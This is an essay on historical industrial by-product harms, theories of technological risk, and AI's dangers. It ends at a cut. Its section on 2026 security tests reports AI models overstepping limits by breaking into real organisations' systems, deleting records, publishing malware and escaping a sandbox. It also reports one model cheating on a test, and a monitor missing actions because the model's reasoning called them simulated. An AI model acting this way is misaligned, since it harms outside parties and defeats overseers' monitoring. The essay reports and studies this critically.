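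The danger of nuclear fallout became widely known in March 1954, when an American test in the Pacific was much larger than planned. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. Nine years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the open air.

### Delay, victims and recovery

The time it took people to recognise these harms was often shorter than the time it took them to act.

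| Harm | Source in use from | Early clear warning | First strong limit | Warning to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal smoke in London | Middle Ages | 1661 | 1956 | 295 years |
| Leaded petrol in the United States | 1923 | 1922 | 1973 | 51 years |
| CFCs | about 1930 | 1974 | 1987 | 13 years |
| Fallout from open-air tests | 1945 | 1954 | 1963 | 9 years |

The choice of dates is open to argument, since some physicists foresaw fallout before 1945 and CFC spray cans disappeared from American shops in the late 1970s. But the contrast between leaded petrol and CFCs holds for any reasonable choice. Experts warned about lead before the first sale, but this was evidently not enough, because the United States took half a century to limit it. Nobody warned about CFCs for more than forty years, yet governments agreed on a treaty within thirteen years of the first warning.

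The strength of the evidence explains part of the contrast. Companies that sold leaded petrol also paid for most of the research on its safety, so independent evidence came late. University chemists discovered the CFC problem, and a sudden hole over the Antarctic was harder to dismiss than a slight fall in children's test scores. The availability of substitutes also mattered. By the late 1980s, the few large companies that made CFCs expected to be able to sell replacements. The makers of leaded petrol had insisted in the 1920s that there was no alternative, a claim that Kovarik's *Ethyl lead gas history* calls false. Half a century later, the catalytic converter gave the car industry its own reason to want unleaded fuel. Similarly, London could not have cleared its air without gas, electricity and smokeless fuels to replace coal.

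The people harmed usually had little say in the decisions that exposed them. Factory workers were the first to die from tetraethyl lead, and children near busy roads were among the most exposed once it was widely used. The smog was worst for the old, the very young and people with weak lungs. Families who drank contaminated milk in the 1950s did not know what was in it. Taxpayers born after Hanford's last reactor stopped making plutonium are paying much of the cleanup cost. But ozone loss threatened people in rich countries as well as poor ones, which may be another reason the governments of rich countries acted quickly.

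How far a harm has declined also depends on what happens after people stop causing it. Blood lead falls within a few years, though lead remains in the soil of old cities. CFCs leave the air over many decades. Hanford's waste will remain dangerous until someone treats it, although production ended almost forty years ago. No country has ended the industries behind the gas attack at Ypres, because the world needs chlorine for clean water and plastics, so governments could only forbid its use as a weapon. In 2023, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

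## Why technical progress keeps producing new dangers

Coal smoke, leaded petrol, CFCs and poison gas did harm in very different ways, but four writers have argued that dangers like these share a cause, and that more will follow as technology improves. The mathematician John von Neumann blamed the limited size of the earth, while the sociologist Ulrich Beck blamed the way industry creates wealth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points to the unpredictability of invention, and the physicist Michael Nielsen points to the nature of scientific understanding. If any of them is right, AI that speeds up research may also bring new dangers sooner.

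### Von Neumann and the size of the earth

Von Neumann had worked on the atomic bomb and early computers, and in 1955 he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), he argued that the Industrial Revolution had been fairly safe until the early twentieth century because it had room to spread. Industry could move into new territory and countries could join into larger political units, which relieved the tensions that technology created.

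Faster transport and communication used up that room. Human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities, so people used extra speed to do more over a wider area in the same time. A rider might carry an order 100 kilometres in a day. A jet airliner of the 1950s, flying at 800 kilometres an hour and ignoring stops for fuel, could carry it about 19,000 kilometres in the same time, and no two places on earth are much more than 20,000 kilometres apart. Past that point, more speed can only cut the time people have to respond, and von Neumann thought nuclear weapons had already left defenders too little.

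His other premise was that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". The knowledge needed to weaken a hurricane, for instance, would also help a country use the weather as a weapon. Governments had tried to keep military science apart from open science, but in his experience the separation lasted perhaps five years. A ban on a dangerous branch of technology would have to last much longer and cover the whole world, because any country that broke it would gain an advantage.

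Von Neumann expected the crisis to grow far worse by 1980, although he gave some of his forecasts only "a few decades".

| What von Neumann expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Energy might become free, like air | Oil prices rose steeply in 1973 and 1979, and reactors supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity in 1980 |
| People would probably begin to control the climate | Cloud seeding stayed small, and its effects were hard to prove |
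| States would exploit any such power | US aircraft seeded clouds over Indochina from 1967 to 1972 to muddy supply routes, and a treaty against hostile uses took effect in 1978 |
| Computers would run industrial processes and help with planning | They did, and spread much further |
| More countries would gain great destructive power | The number with nuclear weapons rose from three in 1955 to nine today |
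| He declined to say whether there would be a major war | The superpowers did not fight each other directly, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 |

He was badly wrong about energy and much too early on climate control. He was more accurate about the general direction of later dangers, since several of them affected the whole planet. He suggested that carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil had already warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Later records show less warming by 1955, but he had the mechanism right. He took the warming as a sign that people could learn to control the climate, but it was a by-product that they have struggled to stop.

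The treaty on CFCs is the best evidence against von Neumann's view that only an authority powerful enough to have settled the world's political conflicts could enforce a ban on a technology. As Nielsen points out on the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Could Powerful AI Break Our Fragile World?*, every country signed it, and the world replaced a whole technology. Von Neumann could fairly have replied that governments gave up a few chemicals and kept refrigeration, which is much easier than giving up a branch of chemistry. Even so, the treaty shows that countries can ban a harmful product when they have a substitute.

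### Beck and the production of risk

Von Neumann worried mainly about war, while Beck, writing in West Germany thirty years later, worried about the ordinary output of factories and power stations. In the first chapter of *Risk Society* (1986), *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, he argues that industry systematically produces risks along with wealth. Poor societies tolerate pollution because industry helps them escape hunger. As hunger recedes, people have less reason to tolerate it, while the hazards keep growing with industry. Political conflict then shifts from who gets the wealth towards who bears the risks. Beck thought this shift had begun in West Germany by the early 1970s.

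Modern risks are also harder to notice than the filth in a medieval street, because people can't smell radioactivity or traces of pesticide in milk. They need experts to tell them about a danger, and the experts can play it down. Beck's best example is a 1985 report in which German environmental advisers wrote that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average". Beck answered that if two men have two apples and one man eats both, they have eaten one each on average. In the same report, the advisers noted dangerous concentrations in some children who lived near industrial sources.

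Beck also predicted a "boomerang effect", in which risks eventually reach the people who profit from them, because pollution and fallout cross borders and affect everyone. Ozone loss fits that description, but lead does not, since factory workers and children near busy roads suffered most. Twenty years later, in *Living in the world risk society*, Beck (2006) stated a nearly opposite law that fits the history of lead better: "catastrophic risk follows the poor".

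Critics object that people in rich countries have never been safer. Life expectancy rose by decades while Beck's hazards were supposedly multiplying, so his "risk society" may be a product of comfort and alarming news reports. Beck replied in the 2006 lecture that a risk is the anticipation of a catastrophe, and that people who expect a catastrophe feel compelled to act even if the world is objectively safer than before. This reply defends his claim about politics, but not the claim that industry makes life more dangerous, because voters could worry more about chemicals every year while chemicals killed fewer of them.

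In the lecture, Beck also distinguished between two sources of danger that his book had not separated. Ecological and financial crises are unintended side effects. Terrorist attacks are deliberate, and the attackers look for and exploit a modern society's weak points, as the hijackers of September 2001 did with passenger aircraft. Regulators can study past accidents to make side effects less likely, but an attacker can study the same record and choose something new. Beck warned that genetic engineering, communications technology and AI could together allow individuals to wage war. Bostrom later made a similar possibility central to his argument.

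### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball by luck.

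Other people's inventions have destroyed civilisations, however. Bostrom suggests that European advances in ocean travel and warfare were a black ball for many indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. His example also weakens von Neumann's history, because much of the land that made industrial expansion look safe belonged to other people.

To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagines a nuclear bomb that needs no fissile material. Suppose Leo Szilard had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, idle physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. No police force could have collected all the world's glass, metal and batteries.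 Millions of people would have been able to destroy a city, and a few would have wanted to, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

From this Bostrom builds a general hypothesis. If technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

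- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when countries' vital interests conflict.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. He describes four ways it could happen.

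| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can devastate civilisation | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | Nuclear arsenals that reward whichever side strikes first |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C |
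| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and well-meaning people cause a disaster by using it | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

The nuclear programme's own physicists worried that it might pose a type 0 risk. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations correctly showed that it would not. In the 1954 test that sickened the Marshall Islanders, the hydrogen bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the 6 million that American scientists had predicted. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would add nothing to the blast. Bostrom thinks it lucky that scientists got this calculation wrong and not the one about the atmosphere. On a much smaller scale, CFCs combined the hidden risk of type 0 with the many small contributions of type 2b.

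Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also fears that planning around extreme and unlikely cases will produce bad policy. His demand for data is a good answer to anyone who says the world is already growing more vulnerable, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because a black ball need not follow any trend. In 1944, for example, nobody could have predicted a 21-kiloton explosion by plotting the size of past bombs.

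### What the urn's arithmetic assumes

Suppose that each major invention has a 1 per cent chance of making a disaster possible. The chance that *n* inventions are all safe is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is dangerous is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each invention independently has a 1 per cent chance of making a disaster possible, the chance that at least one of 100 inventions does so is 1 − 0.366, or 63 per cent. This chance passes one half at the 69th invention and approaches certainty if invention never stops. People might still prevent the disaster.

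The figure of 1 per cent is only an illustration, and it can't be right for inventions in general. If it were, the chance of making 1,000 inventions without a black ball would have been about 1 in 23,000, and people have made far more than that since 1760. The absence of a black ball so far is weak evidence about inventions that would kill everyone, since nobody would be left to observe the result. But a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would have left survivors to record it. So either the risk per invention is much lower than 1 per cent, or only a few inventions carry it, or it is higher now than it used to be.

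The calculation also assumes that inventions are independent and their risk is constant. Bostrom says that in a more realistic version of his urn, some of the balls would be tied together with string, so that drawing one pulls out others, and some would have a texture that hints at their colour. These changes make a large difference to the result.

| Assumption about 100 inventions | Chance of at least one dangerous invention |
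|---|---|
| Each has an independent 1% risk | 63% |
| They come in ten groups of ten, and each group has a 1% chance of being dangerous as a whole | 10% |
| Either every invention has a 2% risk or none has any, with even odds | 43% |
| The risk starts at 1% and falls by a fiftieth with each invention | 35% |
| The risk rises steadily from 1% to 3% | 87% |

When inventions are linked, a dangerous one is less likely to turn up, but if one does, nine more come with it. Each safe draw is some evidence that the urn holds no black balls, if nobody knows whether it does. If the risk falls by a fiftieth with each draw, the total risk never exceeds 39 per cent, however many inventions there are. A black ball is therefore certain in the long run only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough, and the urn model doesn't show whether it is shrinking.

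### Nielsen on dual use

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that deep understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use", which is a reason to think the risk will grow. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that can outperform people at virtually any mental task. His main example is quantum mechanics, which helped scientists create semiconductors, new materials and much of modern medicine, but also nuclear weapons. He can't see how anyone could have had the benefits without the bomb, since they all rest on the same theory of matter.

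A superintelligent AI would make discoveries much faster and let people with little training use them. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects armies, rival companies and idealists to build versions that don't refuse. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent only a few hundred dollars retraining a freely available language model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. He thinks people worry too much about whether AI will escape human control, because the power it gives people would be dangerous either way.

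In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares building a safe AI system to making matches that can't start a dangerous fire. Societies protect themselves from fire mainly through measures outside the match, such as building codes, safer materials and alarms. The United States spent more than $300 billion on this in 2014. Nielsen thinks AI needs similar protection outside the system, and that companies will provide too little of it because the benefits go to everyone, not just their customers.

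He calls his central premise an observation about the world so far and says he can't prove that it always holds. In biology, someone who learns to turn a process down can often turn it up too, but he concedes that this pattern doesn't fit the atomic bomb, which depends on a chain reaction.

Even if all deep knowledge is dual use, the harmful use may be much harder than the helpful one. Nielsen reports that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, believed there was a very simple way to make a nuclear weapon, and that at least two people later worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody built them, probably because fissile material was so hard to get. Controls on that material helped protect the world after the knowledge had spread. Understanding is most dangerous when the other ingredients are easy to get, which is why Nielsen worries more about biology.

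The reply he takes most seriously is that institutions will deal with each problem as it appears, as they did with the ozone layer. He agrees that this has worked for thousands of inventions and will keep working for a while, but he thinks it depends on new capabilities arriving slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

### The argument from speed

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse (2025) think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If the past hundred years had happened at that pace, they write, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who helped to negotiate its end, wrote that a decision made in 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

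People would not speed up along with their technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest picturing the same century at its normal pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

When invention speeds up, more inventions arrive while a society is still responding to an earlier one. Governments agreed on the CFC treaty 13 years after the first warning, so 15 years is a reasonable round figure for a response. In that time, 15 major inventions arrive at a rate of one a year, and 150 at a rate of ten a year. If the risk per invention stays at the urn's 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of them is dangerous rises from about 14 to 78 per cent.

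But this assumes the response time stays fixed, and AI could shorten that too. If responses also became ten times faster, they would take 18 months, and only 15 inventions would arrive in the meantime, as before. Responses can be much faster in an emergency. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators in several countries had authorised vaccines by that December, whereas earlier vaccines had usually taken several years or more. In the CFC case, 11 of the 13 years passed before anyone reported the ozone hole, and better measurements might have saved most of those 11 years.

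Other parts of a response are harder to speed up. Suppose that research and engineering take 10 of the 15 years, and negotiation and law take 5. If AI makes only the first part ten times faster, the response takes 6 years, and 60 inventions arrive in that time. That is much better than 150, but still four times as many as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI advisers to help, but think that human brains and institutional timetables will limit the pace of good decisions. Some delays are physical. CFCs would have stayed in the air for decades even if governments had signed the treaty in a week.

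Counting inventions may also overstate how much defensive work is needed, because one defence can protect against many threats. A fire code, for example, covers fires that its writers never imagined. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend such defences against new diseases, including ultraviolet lighting for indoor spaces and stocks of protective equipment, which people could put in place before they know which disease they will face.

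The argument from speed is the most persuasive of these for AI because it needs the fewest assumptions. It doesn't require a black ball, or inventions to become more dangerous. It fails only if responses speed up about as much as discovery does, and parliaments, courts and treaty negotiations show little sign of that. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should prepare for fast progress, but not that it would be worse than slow progress.

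### Bans, surveillance and day-to-day judgement

Von Neumann rejected bans on dangerous branches of technology. He would have preferred to abolish war, but doubted that memories of the last war would restrain people for long. The remaining option was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Bostrom agrees that stopping technology is hopeless, but thinks people can influence the order in which inventions arrive by speeding up protective ones and holding back the most dangerous. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not be worth an easier route to a bomb.

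Nielsen is even more hopeful about steering research. He argues that far more technologies are possible than anyone will ever invent, so institutions help to decide which ones exist. He describes how scientists publicly gave up work towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. They set aside one dangerous project and kept the rest of biology, a separation that von Neumann thought could last only about ten years. The scientists announced their decision in December 2024, so it is too early to say who was right.

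The sharpest disagreement is over state power. Bostrom argues that only extremely effective policing and strong global governance would protect the world against most kinds of black ball. In the most extreme version he imagines, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI scans for suspicious activity. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person each year, which is about 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledges that such a system could entrench a tyranny and does not say whether it would be worth the risk. Beck feared that governments would restrict liberty to stop terrorism, and end up destroying the open society without removing the threat. He hoped instead that shared dangers would push rival states and citizens' groups to cooperate. Nielsen accepts that safety often requires surveillance but wants technical limits on it, such as encryption that would let companies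 screen orders for synthetic DNA while keeping customers' data private. He admits that nobody yet knows how to build a whole system that works this way.

Von Neumann and Bostrom also differ on how much to do in advance. Von Neumann thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe, and asked only for patience, flexibility and intelligence. Bostrom, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, wants institutions in place before the danger is clear, because institutions take years to build. Von Neumann's approach suits a danger like CFCs, which gave people time to notice a mistake and correct it, but it would not have helped if anyone could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

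## Which dangerous by-products AI has, and whether they can be separated from its benefits

Von Neumann thought useful and harmful techniques lay too close together to separate. For AI in late 2026, whether they can be separated depends on the danger. Engineers could remove most of the pollution from data centres without changing what AI can do, but a model that is good at repairing software is also good at finding ways to break into it. AI also has a danger with no clear precedent in coal smoke or leaded petrol, because in tests during 2026 models broke into real organisations' computer systems although nobody had asked them to attack anyone real.

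### Electricity and emissions

Running AI models takes a great deal of electricity, and producing that electricity from coal or gas causes harm. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the consumption of all data centres in 2025 at 485 billion kilowatt-hours, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity demand. The total rose by 17 per cent that year, and consumption at data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50 per cent.

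The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, or 3 per cent of world demand, and AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030. That is growth of about 25 per cent a year, half the rate of 2025. The IEA expects this slowdown because chips, grid connections and power equipment are all in short supply.

In the same projections, emissions from data centres double to around 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes now. The 2035 figure would be about 2 per cent of emissions from electricity generation. In an earlier presentation, the IEA (2025) allowed for as much as 500 million tonnes, or 1.5 per cent of all emissions from energy. By either estimate, AI is a small part of the world's climate problem, although its share is growing.

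The effects are larger in some places, such as the United States, where data centres are on course to cause almost half of the growth in electricity demand up to 2030. Some developers there plan to build gas power stations on their own sites because grid connections take too long.

In principle, this harm is easy to separate from the benefit, because a chip does the same work on solar or nuclear power as on gas. London's air improved once people had other ways to heat their homes, and data centres already have other sources of power. The obstacles are cost and delay. Efficiency alone is unlikely to solve the problem. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but people are turning to tasks such as video generation, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

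AI's indirect effects on energy use could be larger than the data centres' own consumption. The IEA estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. It also estimates that known uses of AI could save about 3 per cent of final energy consumption by then if companies adopted them widely.

### Undisclosed political advertising

Harms from use are harder to measure, because they happen wherever people use the product. Political advertising is one of the few cases with a count. The Wesleyan Media Project tracks American campaign advertising. By 11 October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, it had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70 per cent of them did not disclose the use of AI, Fortune reported that month.

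The count covers very different uses of AI. Some campaigns used it in place of stock footage, which probably misled nobody about anything important. Others made deepfakes, including a monologue that a Texas Senate candidate never delivered. The 70 per cent measures how often campaigns did not disclose their use of AI, not how many voters they deceived or whether any of them changed their vote.

A fabricated speech also fits the category of by-product less well than leaded petrol does, because a campaign that invents a rival's words may want voters to believe them. The unintended part of the harm is that many such videos together might lead voters to doubt genuine recordings as well. An end-use rule requiring labels would deal with much of this harm without taking video tools away from anyone, if campaigns obeyed it and viewers noticed the labels.

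### Finding flaws in software

Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw in a program and work out what it would let an outsider do. Their work differs only in the last step, which is writing either a fix or an exploit. Developers who make a model better at repairing software therefore also make it better at most of the work of attacking it, and an attack tool built with such a model is an enabled weapon. Much of biology is dual use in the same way.

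PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, needed emergency repairs in October 2026. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes two flaws that let an outsider run commands on almost any server using PHP, without logging in. The security firm Calif found the first in August with the help of an OpenAI model, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's security company Wiz independently found both flaws some weeks later, using models from Google and OpenAI. News of the flaws spread before a fix was ready, and British and European cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. PHP's developers released the fix on 21 October.

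OpenAI presented the episode as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif was more cautious and thought its own knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Calif had also used only generally available models, so a skilled attacker might have made the same search.

Amazon saw attempts to exploit the PHP flaws from 17 October, days before the flaws became public, according to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026). Experts told Greig on 23 October that no attempt had yet succeeded and that most of the attack code in circulation worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The US cybersecurity agency confirmed on 26 October that attackers had exploited the flaws. But the mass exploitation that many feared had not appeared by the next day, according to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach,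 2026).

By 29 October, one security firm had counted at least six successful attacks. Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that another firm alleged a Chinese group had broken into servers affiliated with the US government.

The defenders did well, but it is hard to know how much credit belongs to AI. They had a head start of about two months, and the flaws were also hard to exploit. An easier one might have done great damage in the days between the first news and the fix. The repairs weren't finished either. According to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026), PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which remained because an October repair was incomplete.

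Criminals are also using AI to find software flaws. In May 2026 Google said it had disrupted a group that was planning a mass attack through a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Google had high confidence that the group had probably used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, according to Pan (2026), in *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*. Nobody can remove the knowledge that helps attackers from a model and keep the knowledge that helps defenders. But people can influence who searches for flaws first and how quickly everyone else installs the repairs.

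### Tests that reached real companies

AI companies test how well their models can break into computers, partly to learn what a criminal could do with them. In a common exercise, the tester invents a company and tells the model to retrieve secret information from its network. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during such exercises.

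The same outside firm built all four exercises. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open. The instructions did not say which systems the model should leave alone. As is usual in these tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work.

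| Model | How its written reasoning described the real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | As a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it | Published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed |
| An internal research model | As a copy of the whole internet | Stopped once it identified the systems as real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | As a real company that was part of the exercise | Continued the attack and deleted some records |
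| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | As machines set up for the exercise | Tried eight times to abandon the task, but also broke into outside systems |

In July, Anthropic first described three of these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning so often called the internet a simulation, but by September it had revised that assessment. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and gave it clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the history of the task were much more likely to identify it as coming from a real system.

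Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing, and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, no cooperation between models and no aim beyond the exercise. It also admitted that in July it had drawn overly strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written. The research model's decision to stop should be interpreted with similar caution, because the model usually continued when Anthropic re-ran that part of the test.

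Google and Meta had similar cases. In August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company, and blamed a mistake by Irregular, an independent testing firm, according to Gold in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test also run by Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the invented company in the exercise had the same name as a real one, and that the model stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. Irregular said that the same security problems had led to incidents with other companies' models.

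These cases are therefore not independent examples of careless testing, but they are more informative about the models, because systems from different developers attacked real organisations when a similar mistake made it possible.

Two other incidents happened without that mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and in 9 of its 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In an OpenAI test, where nobody had left a connection open, an AI agent got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI's models then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on the test.

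### Does "by-product" still fit?

Nobody wanted these break-ins, so they meet the definition of a by-product, but they don't fit neatly into any of the three kinds. They happened during development, as Hanford's waste did during the making of plutonium, but no fixed process produced them. The testers meant the models to attack computers, but not the ones they broke into. Although the models acted as weapons, no person had chosen the targets.

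Runaway steam engines are one possible precedent. A steam engine that suddenly loses its load can speed up until it breaks apart, and from the 1780s James Watt's firm fitted its engines with governors that cut the steam when the engine ran too fast. A runaway engine only does more of what it was already doing, so one simple device can prevent most of the damage. When Anthropic tested a filter that blocked individual actions, Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different action to the same end. The filter usually blocked that too, but it had to handle new attempts rather than a single known motion.

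Industrial accidents are a better comparison. Fertiliser makers did not intend the explosion at Oppau, and serious factory accidents often happen only when several protections fail, as they did in these tests. The comparison also suggests a remedy, since governments came to inspect factories and require accident reports. In an August letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards on testing and containment, and for a duty to disclose such incidents.

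Unlike a factory fire, an AI model can produce an explanation that misleads the system meant to detect the danger. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems checks a model's actions and written reasoning for dangerous behaviour. It would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning described the surroundings as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them.

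The closest precedent for harm from an AI system's own action may be an employee who breaks the law to finish a job. The employer did not order the harm, but did set the task and supply the means. This kind of harm is best treated as a fourth kind of by-product because it needs a different remedy. Neither cleaner electricity nor keeping models away from criminals reduces it. Developers have to change how the model behaves, and contain it in case that fails.

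Anthropic's experience suggests that developers can reduce AI's dangerous by-products without giving up much usefulness. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included some impossible tasks in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the second version's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake. It no longer thinks they were a particular cause of the laziness, so the conflict it saw between safety and usefulness was mostly not real.

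Later models also behaved better. In simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, while its more capable successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33 per cent. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the tester was trying to provoke misconduct and the models were right when they called the exercise a simulation. But the improvement shows that a more capable model need not be more reckless, although 33 per cent is still far too high for a system with access to real networks.

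### One model, two releases

Anthropic has tried to separate AI's benefits from the danger of misuse by people by controlling access. On 9 November 2026 it released two versions of what its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

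This arrangement gives the public most of the model's abilities while making some dangerous uses much harder. But the filters and the vetting of customers are what separate the dangerous uses from the beneficial ones. The model itself can still both attack and repair software, which is what von Neumann would have expected.

Anthropic's tests of an earlier release, Fable 5, showed that such filters would have blocked all three of the incidents the company studied in depth. They would also have blocked the exercises themselves, which were legitimate, because they reacted to instructions that described a hacking test. An attacker and an authorised tester can make the same request, so a filter that stops one will often stop the other. The second release is for defenders whom the company has checked, so a small firm like Calif might need approval before starting an audit like the one that found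 the PHP flaw.

Vetting customers does much less to prevent harm from a system's own actions. A hospital security team's good intentions won't help if the model mistakes another hospital's network for its target. Approved customers get a model with fewer restrictions on hacking, so they depend more on the model's training and their own precautions.

The arrangement also works only while the developer keeps the model on computers it controls. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A user with suitable hardware can then run the model without an outside filter and cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests, as Esvelt's group did. The developer can't check who is using the model or recall downloaded copies.

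Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the best models with downloadable weights were six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. If that gap persists, restricting a new model keeps its hacking ability out of general circulation for about half a year, compared with the five years or so that von Neumann expected military secrets to last. Half a year can still help defenders. PHP's developers released their first fix about two months after Calif found the first flaw, so defenders with early access could repair many serious flaws before attackers had an equally good model. The delay would help much less at organisations that take years to replace old software, because they would still be running the flawed versions when the downloadable models caught up.

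## Is AI more like a weapon or like industrialisation?

In early 2026, Anthropic's limits on how customers may use its models led to an open conflict with the US Department of Defense. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. When it refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting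 of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it likely to grant the request.

### The weapon argument

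The idea that no government could leave such a company alone is older than the dispute. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, expected superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage to whoever had it. He thought no start-up could handle it, and compared the present arrangement to the United States developing atomic bombs "by letting Uber just improvise". He predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.

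In January 2026, the US government was preparing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called this "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Others later used the comparison against his company.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, drew the conclusion a few weeks later, in a passage that Gruber (2026) quotes at length. The argument has five steps:

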